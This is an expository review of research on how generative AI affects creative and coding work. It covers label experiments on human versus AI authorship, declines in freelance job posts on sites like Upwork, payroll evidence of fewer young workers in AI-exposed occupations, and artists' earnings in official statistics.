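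Chen and colleagues also found that people tend to attribute work they like to humans. Respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. Respondents named a favourite only after judging every picture, so the order of the questions might have caused this, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a poetry experiment where 230 readers rated each poem before guessing its author. A seller of unlabelled AI work may therefore benefit from buyers' belief that a human made it, without claiming so.

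### What a label is worth

To isolate the effect of beliefs about who made a work, researchers show everyone the same work and change only the label. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) also measured what people would pay. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had.

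The researchers stopped the story in the middle and asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They then drew a price at random, and readers who had offered at least that much paid the drawn price and got the ending. Readers had nothing to gain by understating their offers, because an offer decided only whether they bought the ending, not what they paid.

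Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the biggest gaps in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Yet both groups offered practically the same amount of money, about 18 cents on average, and of work. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing offered no more when they thought Brown was the author.

That result casts doubt on surveys of the "human premium", the extra amount people say they would pay for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but none of them had to spend any money. Abel and Johnson's test also has weaknesses, because the sums were tiny and readers made their offers in private, when they already wanted to know how the story ended. Somebody choosing a novel as a present, or a painting for the living room, might pay for the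 story of the person who made it.

Not every study finds that an AI label lowers ratings. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Claude, with a human name, an AI name or no author. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI name and 4.37 with no author, differences that could be due to chance. The human-AI gap is about 0.14 standard deviations, but with around 80 readers per group, the study cannot rule out a penalty as large as Abel and Johnson's.

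The label did change how much effort readers imagined. They guessed that a story labeled as human-written had taken about 148 minutes to write, and that the same story labeled as AI-written had taken six. People who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. That could be because effort impresses them, or because they assume a story they like must have been hard to write.

Some evidence suggests that labels raise people's opinion of human work more than they lower their opinion of AI work. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found that people who knew the source favoured content by humans but showed no aversion to content by AI, according to MIT Sloan. Horton and colleagues (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, told 405 people they were looking at paintings for sale in a private gallery, and varied whether the labels named a human or an AI. Seeing AI art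 for comparison can make people think more highly of the human work. If that holds in real markets, human artists might benefit from being sold next to AI pictures, provided that buyers can tell which is which.

Buyers often cannot tell whether a person or an AI made a work. ProMarket (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed AI music, and even preferred it, until they learned that AI had made it. It also notes that in March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel over concerns that generative AI had helped to write it. A premium for human work helps authors only if readers believe the label, and dishonest sellers can label AI work as human.

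AI systems that judge writing may also prefer work labelled as human-written. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, varied the labels on passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one anecdote in many styles. People and AI models both favoured the passages labelled as human-written, the models by 25.8 percentage points. This could matter if shops or publishers use models to sort submissions.

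### What experiments hold fixed

Experiments hold prices, entry and competition fixed, which are the things cheap AI work is most likely to change. Noy and Zhang's participants earned the same whether or not other writers had ChatGPT. Outside the experiment everyone has it, and competition could cut the price of a text by up to 40%, the share of writing time that ChatGPT saved. Clients would then have to order two-thirds more texts to keep the same number of writers busy, and a trial of individual writers can't show whether clients would do so.

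The label experiments have a similar gap. Abel and Johnson's readers valued a story at about 18 cents whoever had written it, but each reader saw only one story. In a shop they could compare, and a reader who values a human story and an AI story equally will buy the cheaper one. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that even if disclosure labels made readers like AI books less, a low enough price might still persuade them to buy.

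Experimenters also pay people to read, so when readers in a blind test prefer a human-written text to an AI one, the test doesn't measure whether they would have chosen to read it without being paid.

Auctions with real money come closer to a market. *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich 2026) registered a series of auctions for June and July 2026 with a planned 1,068 participants, each given £12 to bid on pictures or on mugs printed with haiku. Some bidders saw human-made items and others saw AI-made ones. The highest of four bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. But the experimenter fixes the supply at ten items per bidder, so high prices cannot draw in new artists. Bidders also cannot pass up a human-made mug for a cheaper AI-made one.

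## Freelance marketplace records: writing, illustration and coding

Records from freelance marketplaces cover some of the behavior that experiments miss. On sites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, clients spend their own money, and freelancers can cut their prices, switch to other work or leave. A client posts a job with a budget, freelancers bid for it, and the client hires one of them or nobody. The sites make much of this public, so researchers can count new jobs each week and follow a freelancer's contracts over several years.

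Freelance markets should react to AI sooner than ordinary employment. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, three researchers who study Upwork point out that employment contracts adjust slowly, and that an employee's job mixes tasks AI can do with others it can't, such as managing people. A client who buys product descriptions in batches from freelancers can stop posting the job, while a company will not dismiss a copywriter who also runs the newsletter and deals with suppliers just because a model can write the descriptions.

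Freelance sites specialise in short jobs with clear instructions, which are the easiest kind to hand to a model, so freelancers' losses probably overstate what employees face.

### Fewer posts for writing, code and images

The most widely cited count of job posts is *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), which covers about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed site. Clients tag each post with the skills they want, such as proofreading or video editing, and Demirci and colleagues used an algorithm to group tags that often appear together into kinds of work. They then compared work they expected ChatGPT to affect (writing, software and engineering) with work they call manual-intensive (data entry, audio and video). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual work. Posts for image work fell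 by 17% relative to manual work after image generators became available in July 2022.

Posts for manual work were also falling, so the losses in writing and coding were larger than these figures show. Readers can calculate both from the averages in the 2024 working paper by Demirci and colleagues.

| Kind of work | Compared before and after | Change in posts | Change relative to manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
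| Manual | ChatGPT | −12% | |
| Writing | ChatGPT | −39% | −30% |
| Software, apps and websites | ChatGPT | −30% | −21% |
| Engineering | ChatGPT | −21% | −10% |
| Manual | Image generators | −14% | |
| Graphic design | Image generators | −30% | −18% |
| 3D modelling | Image generators | −27% | −16% |

After ChatGPT's release, writing posts fell by 39% and manual posts by 12%. A difference-in-differences analysis attributes the 12% fall to causes that affected the whole site, which leaves a relative fall in writing posts of about 30% (0.61/0.88 ≈ 0.7).

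Manual work is an imperfect comparison group because AI can do some data entry. Data entry posts fell by 21%, compared with 7% each for audio and video. If the comparison included only audio and video, the relative fall in writing would be 34%. The estimated 21% fall relative to manual work is also based on just six kinds of work, three in each group, which leaves a rough uncertainty range of 7% to 33%. Two other statistical methods that depend less on the two groups having had similar trends both give 16%.

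Several checks suggest that AI caused much of the fall. Demirci and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates and found no effect. Posts also fell more in fields that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT". Posts for image work had already fallen 13% relative to manual work by November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had an effect. The evidence is weakest for 3D modelling, where one alternative method shows almost no change.

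### The jobs that remained

Demirci and colleagues also looked at clients who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to manual work, these clients' budgets for writing and coding jobs rose by 5.7% and the number of bids per post rose by 8.6%. The jobs also required slightly more skills, an increase of 0.5% in the working paper and 2.2% in a later version cited in The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Demirci told Marketplace, in *Generative AI is impacting jobs across sectors, report finds*, that employers may be paying more because the remaining jobs need more complex skills or knowledge of AI.

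Average budgets can rise without anyone's pay going up. Suppose a site has ten writing jobs, five with budgets of $50 and five with budgets of $150, for an average of $100. If clients give three of the $50 jobs to ChatGPT, the average of the other seven is about $121, although no client has raised a budget. Comparing the same clients before and after does not remove this effect, because a client can give ChatGPT the simple jobs and keep posting the hard ones.

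Higher budgets did not make up for the lost jobs. If the 5.7% increase applied to all clients, 21% fewer posts would mean that the total money on offer for writing and coding fell by about 17% relative to manual work. The total number of bids must also have fallen, by about 14%, because posts fell by 21% while bids per post rose by only 8.6%. Some freelancers had evidently stopped bidding or bid less often. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024) also found that freelancers on Upwork bid on fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release.

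### What individual freelancers lost

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found much smaller effects on individual freelancers, using the work histories of about 80,000 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the monthly jobs of writers, copyeditors and proofreaders fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. The declines were almost the same for designers, illustrators and image editors, at 2.1% and 5.2%, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

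The gap between Hui and colleagues' 2% and Demirci and colleagues' 30% for writing is smaller than it looks, because the method behind the 2% understates percentage changes when most of the numbers are zeros. Most freelancers start no job in most months, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a formula that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but accepts zeros.

Two other results in the same paper allow a better estimate. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, and writers who did find work took on 4.7% fewer jobs. Suppose 120 out of 1,000 writers normally find work in a month, with three jobs each, for a total of 360 jobs. After ChatGPT, 108 writers find work, with an average of 2.86 jobs each, for a total of about 309, a fall of 14%. The same calculation for earnings gives a fall of about 15%, although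 the earnings figure for writers who still had work is very uncertain.

Several differences between the studies could account for the rest. Hui and colleagues' comparison group includes software developers, whose work ChatGPT also affected, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound. Their data end in April 2023, when the losses were still growing, while Demirci and colleagues' data run until July. Also, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire on the site that Demirci and colleagues studied. If AI mainly drew away clients who were unsure about hiring anyone, posts would have fallen more than paid work.

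Finally, Hui and colleagues could see only the profiles that were still on Upwork in April 2023. Suppose 100 writers share 1,000 jobs equally, then the number of jobs drops to 700 and 20 writers close their accounts. The remaining 80 have an average of 8.75 jobs each, so a study of their profiles would find a loss of 12.5% in a market that had shrunk by 30%, because it would leave out the 20 writers who lost all their Upwork jobs.

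### Top-rated freelancers were not safe

If AI squeezes the middle of the market, the best people should escape the worst of it. Hui and colleagues tested this with several measures of quality, including past earnings, clients' ratings, hourly rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. High scores on these measures did not protect freelancers. Those who had earned more before tended to lose more, but many of these differences could be due to chance. Hui and colleagues state firmly in their Brookings article that skilled freelancers suffered more, but in their paper they call the evidence suggestive, which fits the results better.

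They offer several possible reasons. AI may have helped weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, as it did in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. Top freelancers also charged more and hardly lowered their prices when a cheap alternative arrived. Or they may do kinds of jobs that AI can replace more easily. Without records of bids, prices and who used AI, Hui and colleagues could not tell which reason matters most.

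Later evidence favours the explanation that quality now matters less. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. Contracts in translation, the most exposed field, fell by 7% relative to a field with no exposure, and by 9.6% over the final four quarters. These figures probably also understate the losses, because the paper uses a similar formula and more than half of its quarterly records contain no contract.

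To learn what clients look for, they also predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win in each quarter, using four parts of the profile: self-description, education and work experience, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They ran the prediction with every combination of the four parts and measured how much each part changed the result.

In the most exposed field, the combined contribution of the first three parts fell by 7.8% relative to an unexposed field, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Much of the 7.8% follows automatically from the drop in contracts, because the four contributions have to add up to the predicted demand. The rise for price is small but more informative, because it does not follow automatically. Siddiq and Zhang also found that contracts moved towards cheaper freelancers and that a strong profile brought less extra work than before. They call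 this commoditization, meaning that clients increasingly treat one freelancer's work as interchangeable with another's. One weakness of the study is that it uses hourly rates and qualifications listed in March 2026 as a guide to what clients saw years earlier.

This does not refute the prediction that outstanding people will do well. A good rating on Upwork mostly shows that someone has done reliable work for earlier clients, and the leading people in a field may never need to bid there. In the earlier example, where a rough text is worth $20, a competent one $60 and an outstanding one $300, many top-rated freelancers may be writers who produce the $60 kind.

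### Gains in other skills

Demirci and colleagues sorted work into broad groups, which can hide gains in narrower specialities. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) divided more than three million posts from another unnamed platform, dated January 2021 to September 2023, into 116 sets of skills. They used GPT-4o to label each set, overruling the model where they disagreed with it, and classified 12 sets as work that AI can replace, 59 as work that it complements and 45 as work that it doesn't affect.

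Posts for replaceable work fell by 25% relative to unaffected work, close to the 21% that Demirci and colleagues found. But the number of posts for replaceable work fell by only 7%, which implies that posts for unaffected work grew by about a quarter. Most of the 25% is therefore growth that writers and translators did not share in. On Demirci and colleagues' site, posts fell for every kind of work they compared. Finding similar relative losses in two such different markets makes the result more credible.

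Job posts fell most for routine commercial text. Posts for "About us" pages fell by 59%, for property descriptions by 52%, and for translation between Western European languages by 23%. Nearly all the decline was in jobs lasting one to three weeks.

Complementary work did not gain or lose overall, but posts for building AI chatbots rose by 179% and posts for machine learning by 24%. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* also lists creative writing and explainer videos among the winners. The losers include data science, business analysis and some web design, so technical skills did not always protect freelancers.

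Posts asking for novices fell even in complementary work, although novices gained the most from AI in experiments. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' own junior staff also become more productive with AI, so companies send fewer simple tasks to junior freelancers. If so, AI can make novices better at their work while reducing the number of jobs they can bid for.

### How freelancers responded

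In *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change* (2026), Yiu, Seamans and colleagues studied established freelancers before and after ChatGPT's release. Those whose work was more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid on more valuable contracts.

Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to lower their bids, change fields or go after bigger contracts. Yiu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adjusting. A translator with ten years of good reviews would have little to show a client who needs a video editor, so continuing to translate may be sensible even as translation work becomes scarce. This may partly explain why top freelancers did no better than others in Hui and colleagues' data.

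Moving upmarket may not raise a freelancer's income, because each bidder has a smaller chance of winning a larger contract when many others bid for it. Yiu and colleagues' result covers where freelancers bid, not what they earned.

Freelancers can also respond by using AI to work faster, but their clients have the same tools. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, calls this the "adoption bind".

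### Upwork posts up to 2026

The most recent records come from a November 2026 report by Chin and colleagues, which compared Upwork posts with a sample of about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations to see whether clients hire less for work that people now do with ChatGPT. Content writing is the clearest case, making up 14.5% of the conversations but 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and 2025, content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts as a whole.

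Figures for the following year show that the shift continued, and that it divides programmers as well as writers and artists.

| Kind of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Graphic and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
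| Scripts and small utilities | 1.34% | 0.99% | −26% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |

Web development lost almost two percentage points, more than any other kind of work, while software testing gained more than half a point. This may be because clients now have AI write simple websites and scripts, then hire people to finish and test more complicated programs, though Chin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

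They tested a simple theory of substitution across 63 kinds of work. For each one, they divided its share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If people replace freelancers with ChatGPT, kinds of work with a high ratio should have lost share on Upwork and those with a low ratio should have gained it. This was true of 43 of the 63. If each kind of work had been equally likely to gain or lose share, about 32 would have fit the theory. Of the other 20, six gained share despite a high ratio, and 14 lost share despite a low one.

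The ratio is a poor measure of AI use in programming. The conversations come from consumer accounts, so they leave out much of the coding done with specialised AI tools. Web development makes up only 0.46% of the conversations, so it looks almost untouched by AI, though many clients may have stopped hiring web developers because of it.

The 52% higher budgets for AI-related projects seem to reflect bigger projects, with little evidence that AI skills raise pay per hour. Chin and colleagues found that clients who pay by the hour offer only 1.5% more per hour for AI-related work than for other jobs of the same kind, but buy 41% more hours in the first 90 days. As a result, they spend 43% more on each contract. Clients with more money may also be more likely to post AI projects, and Chin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference.

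Among AI-related projects, the share involving AI-generated text also fell between 2023 and 2025, while the shares for video production, marketing automation and connecting AI models to other software rose.

The authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if readers conclude that AI is reorganising freelance work rather than destroying it. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, and the report prominently displays the least flattering one, on content writing. But the authors chose to present most of the results as shares, which always add up to 100%, so some kinds of work must gain share whenever others lose it.

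Since content-writing posts fell at more than twice the overall rate, posts overall must have fallen too, though the report does not give the size of the drop. Video's share grew by about a third between early 2023 and late 2025. If the total number of posts fell by a quarter over the same period, video editors had about as many posts to bid for as before. A category's share can also fall while its number of posts rises, if the total grows faster.

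The records also stop in June 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled the previous best score on the Remote Labor Index. This gap matters most for video, 3D work and larger programs, where clients have had good reason to keep hiring people.

None of these studies can show where the missing work went. A client who stops posting may be using AI, hiring an employee, paying a favourite freelancer directly or doing without the work. Only company spending records can begin to distinguish these possibilities. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research that freelancers rarely work on several sites at once, which makes it less likely that the lost jobs moved to a rival marketplace.

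## Payrolls, official statistics and creators' own reports

Many people who write, design and code for a living are employees, and freelance marketplaces have no record of them. Payroll records cover millions of them and arrive every month, so economists can track how employers adjust almost as it happens. But payroll records leave out self-employed creators, such as freelance illustrators. The evidence on them is thinner and comes mostly from household surveys and creators' own reports.

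### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The most discussed payroll evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five equal groups.

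Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and only slightly less, by about 4%, in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment in highly exposed occupations may have weakened a little recently, since Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that it shrank by 0.2% in the year to June 2026.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers in 2026 than they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Workers aged 35 to 49 show no such gap, and their numbers in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

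Nearly half of the 19% shortfall is growth that the exposed occupations missed rather than jobs they lost, much like the growth that writers and translators missed in the freelance records of Teutloff and colleagues. Some of the shortfall may also be double counting. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 75 in the others, which is close to the real proportions. If AI leads five of them to work in the less exposed group instead, exposed employment falls by 5%, but the other group grows by almost 7%, so the measured shortfall is 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between groups, but that check would miss a graduate who gives up on software and takes a first job in a hospital.

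The 19% is also not specific to writers, artists and programmers, because the largest occupations in the most exposed fifth are chief executives, customer service representatives, other managers and accountants. Software developers rank seventh, and graphic designers and art directors are in the next fifth down. The result barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations.

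Firms seem to have made the adjustment by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. Reduced hiring can shrink an age group quickly. Suppose a company hires ten developers aged 22 every year and they all stay, so that it employs 40 developers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to seven a year, it will have 28 of them four years later without having dismissed anyone.

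Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so they could miss some pay cuts. Still, employers rarely cut salaries, and a firm that needs less junior work will usually find it easier to leave a post empty, whereas freelancers have no such protection against lower prices.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a whole task or works through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these conversations to occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. The effect shrank steadily with age. Collaborative use was associated with slightly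 higher employment among workers over 40. This is roughly what we would expect if AI substitutes for beginners and complements experienced staff, and it is hard to see why interest rates or remote work would produce the same pattern. The losses were also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in many other ways.

### Software developers by age

Programmers are the clearest example. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025, while the number of older developers kept growing. ADP Research reports the same 20% decline as of July 2025, compared with almost 11% for young customer service workers. Employment of developers aged 26 to 30 was mostly flat that month.

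The decline may since have reached people in their late twenties. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, updates the series monthly with ADP. In the October 2026 release, employment shows a large decline among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth in all older groups.

Measuring from a peak makes any fall look larger, and late 2022 was the end of an extraordinary hiring boom in technology. Young developers' base pay also grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring lower-paid juniors, which would raise average pay in the same way that average budgets rose on freelance sites.

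### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic

ChatGPT's effect is hard to isolate because it was released amid other changes. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to regret it. Remote work had become normal, and students who had taken part of their degrees online were about to graduate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

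They tested most of the rival explanations. In the version of the test that goes back to 2018, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

| Allowing for | Employment change at ages 22 to 25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed (percentage points) | Rough uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
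| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation. The occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates did not explain the drop in entry-level hiring in particular well, and the gap has kept widening since rates stopped rising and began to fall. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates hurt software firms in 2022.

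Remote work is a more serious rival explanation, because beginners may learn less when they don't work alongside colleagues, and so be worth less to an employer. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted the fall. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which is hard to explain by remote work alone.

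Allowing for education halves the estimate, and its uncertainty range then includes zero. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, the halved figure is closer to the truth. But if AI hurts graduates because it has absorbed what textbooks teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. Nobody can settle this with the present data, partly because the least exposed fifth contains no occupation in which more than 35% of workers have degrees. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed and rose in the least exposed, which supports AI as a cause. There the gap extends to workers up to age 30.

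Pandemic hiring is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It was back at its starting level by November 2022 and has since fallen by about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal, it would have stopped at the starting level.

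That is a fair reply to anyone who blames over-hiring alone. But the fall began more than two years before ChatGPT, at about five points a year, and has continued since at a little under five. A slow decline in junior office work that began for other reasons would produce much the same pattern. The 2025 version of the paper played down this problem, saying that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models spread.

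The Stanford lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, later than is usually claimed, and that non-AI causes probably drove the earlier ones. Some of the 2023 fall in young developers' employment therefore probably came from the end of a boom. Earlier versions of the study led with estimated declines of 13% and then 16%, controlling for each firm's overall hiring. After improvements to the data, those estimates still show a decline but, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they depend more on the researcher's choices.

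### Do other data agree?

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the ones in the sample have all survived since 2021. Total employment at the sampled firms grew by 6.3% from late 2022 to mid-2026, about twice the national rate. The sample mostly leaves out start-ups and small design studios, along with any young people who found work there instead.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations grew by 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, and revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of it. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources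 nearly match, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Those industries employ most of the programmers, designers and copywriters with office jobs, so the payroll result is more trustworthy for these workers than for the economy as a whole.

Evidence from other national data is mixed. The Stanford lab's round-up includes work by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found little relationship between exposure and total employment in the government's monthly household survey. That survey is imprecise for this purpose because it reaches only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, while the ADP sample has at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25 alone. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used administrative records and found that hiring of young people in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release, though part of that decline may have begun earlier.

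Danish data allow a sharper test, because researchers can link what workers say about AI to official records of their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers encouraged the use of chatbots. In a later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they rule out effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The same limit held for early-career jobs, heavy users and workplaces that had invested substantially in AI. The work itself did change, with new tasks such as checking AI output, and some people who adopted the tools moved into better-paid occupations.

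This conflicts less with the American payroll data than it first appears to. According to the Stanford lab's round-up, Humlum and Vestergaard also find the American age pattern in Denmark, with young people losing ground in exposed occupations. But in Denmark the pattern appears whether or not a firm encourages its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect the firms that encourage its use most to have cut the most.

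A comparison between firms could miss a real effect of AI. Staff may use chatbots whether or not their employer approves, a firm may hold back on hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, and competition from firms that use AI could shrink those that don't. All three possibilities are plausible, but they are also convenient for anyone who has already decided that AI is to blame. The Danish result should lower confidence in that explanation.

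American data on firms suggest the opposite. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, also in the round-up, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already looking for savings may be quicker both to buy it and to stop hiring juniors.

Norway has the highest rate of AI use at work in Europe, at 35% of workers in 2025 against an EU average of 15%. Researchers there reasoned that any effect on jobs should therefore appear early in Norway, and compared 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more and less exposed to AI before and after November 2022. They did not find displacement, according to *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026). Labour laws and hiring customs differ between Scandinavia and the United States, and either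 could delay an effect without preventing it.

### Adverts for software jobs

Job adverts show employers' demand for workers before payroll data show any hiring. The best-known series comes from the job site Indeed, whose index of American software development adverts is set to 100 for February 2020. On 23 January 2026, adverts were 31.8% below that level, according to the site's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). By 1 May the index was 72.14, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026).

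In later figures from Indeed Hiring Lab, adverts for software jobs were 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level and would have to rise by 38% to return to it, while adverts for all jobs were close to their pre-pandemic level. But since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, software adverts have risen by almost 15%, while all adverts have fallen by 7%.

This pattern extends beyond software. Between May 2022 and May 2026, job adverts tended to fall more in occupations more exposed to AI. Over the last of those four years, however, adverts tended to recover most in the more exposed occupations.

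An optimistic reading is that this is the productivity effect, with cheaper code raising demand for people who can direct and finish it. The dates fit that reading, but they also fit a simpler one in which employers cut too deeply after 2022 and are now correcting. Hiring Lab itself warns that the coincidence with Claude Code does not prove cause. Software's share of all adverts has not been rising in Germany and France, which complicates any worldwide explanation.

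Job adverts are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that generative AI led employers to post more jobs that they were less determined to fill.

Senior roles supplied 71% of the increase in software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title supplied 37%, with some overlap. Indeed Hiring Lab takes this as a sign that the recovery favours experienced people. But it also reports, in an analysis of seniority, that senior roles made up 69.3% of all software adverts in the first quarter of 2026. If both analyses classify jobs in the same way, senior roles' share of the increase was about the same as their share of the market.

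That mix leaves few openings for beginners. Only 4.5% of software job adverts were for entry-level roles, compared with 46% of adverts across the economy. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology adverts rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the already small entry-level share fell by just over one point.

This may help reconcile the adverts with the payrolls, where 22- to 25-year-olds are the ones losing ground. Jobs in Indeed's mid-level category typically require two to four years of experience, so a 24-year-old developer looking for a second job would be competing in the category that shrank most. Indeed Hiring Lab lists AI, remote work, higher interest rates and the correction after the pandemic boom as possible causes of the change, but does not choose between them.

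### Artists in official statistics

Unlike most programmers, many artists have no employer, so payrolls alone are a poor guide to how they are doing. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) combines US data from 2017 to 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs and wages at employers and from the American Community Survey, which asks households about work and so includes freelancers.

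Makridis compared artistic occupations by their exposure to language models. Composers and music directors score about 0.70, animators and special effects artists 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. If AI were cutting artists' earnings, composers should have done worse than dancers after 2022.

Through at least 2024, earnings differed little between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and if anything were slightly higher in the exposed ones. The evidence on employment is less clear, and job growth was weaker in some highly exposed occupations in 2023. In the household survey, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but part of that advantage faded in 2024. Their working hours rose from 2022 and stayed high. If the advantage keeps fading while their hours stay high, these artists will earn less per hour.

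Surveys by the polling firm Gallup, where Makridis is a researcher, suggest one reason earnings held up. About one in four artists who answered said they used AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall, and artists were more likely than others to use it to generate ideas. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis concludes that AI is reorganising creative work more than destroying it.

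The result is evidence against a general collapse, but it is weaker evidence about illustrators. The exposure index rates what language models can do, while the obvious threat to illustrators is image generators. The method also compares artists only with other artists, so it would miss a loss that affected them all equally.

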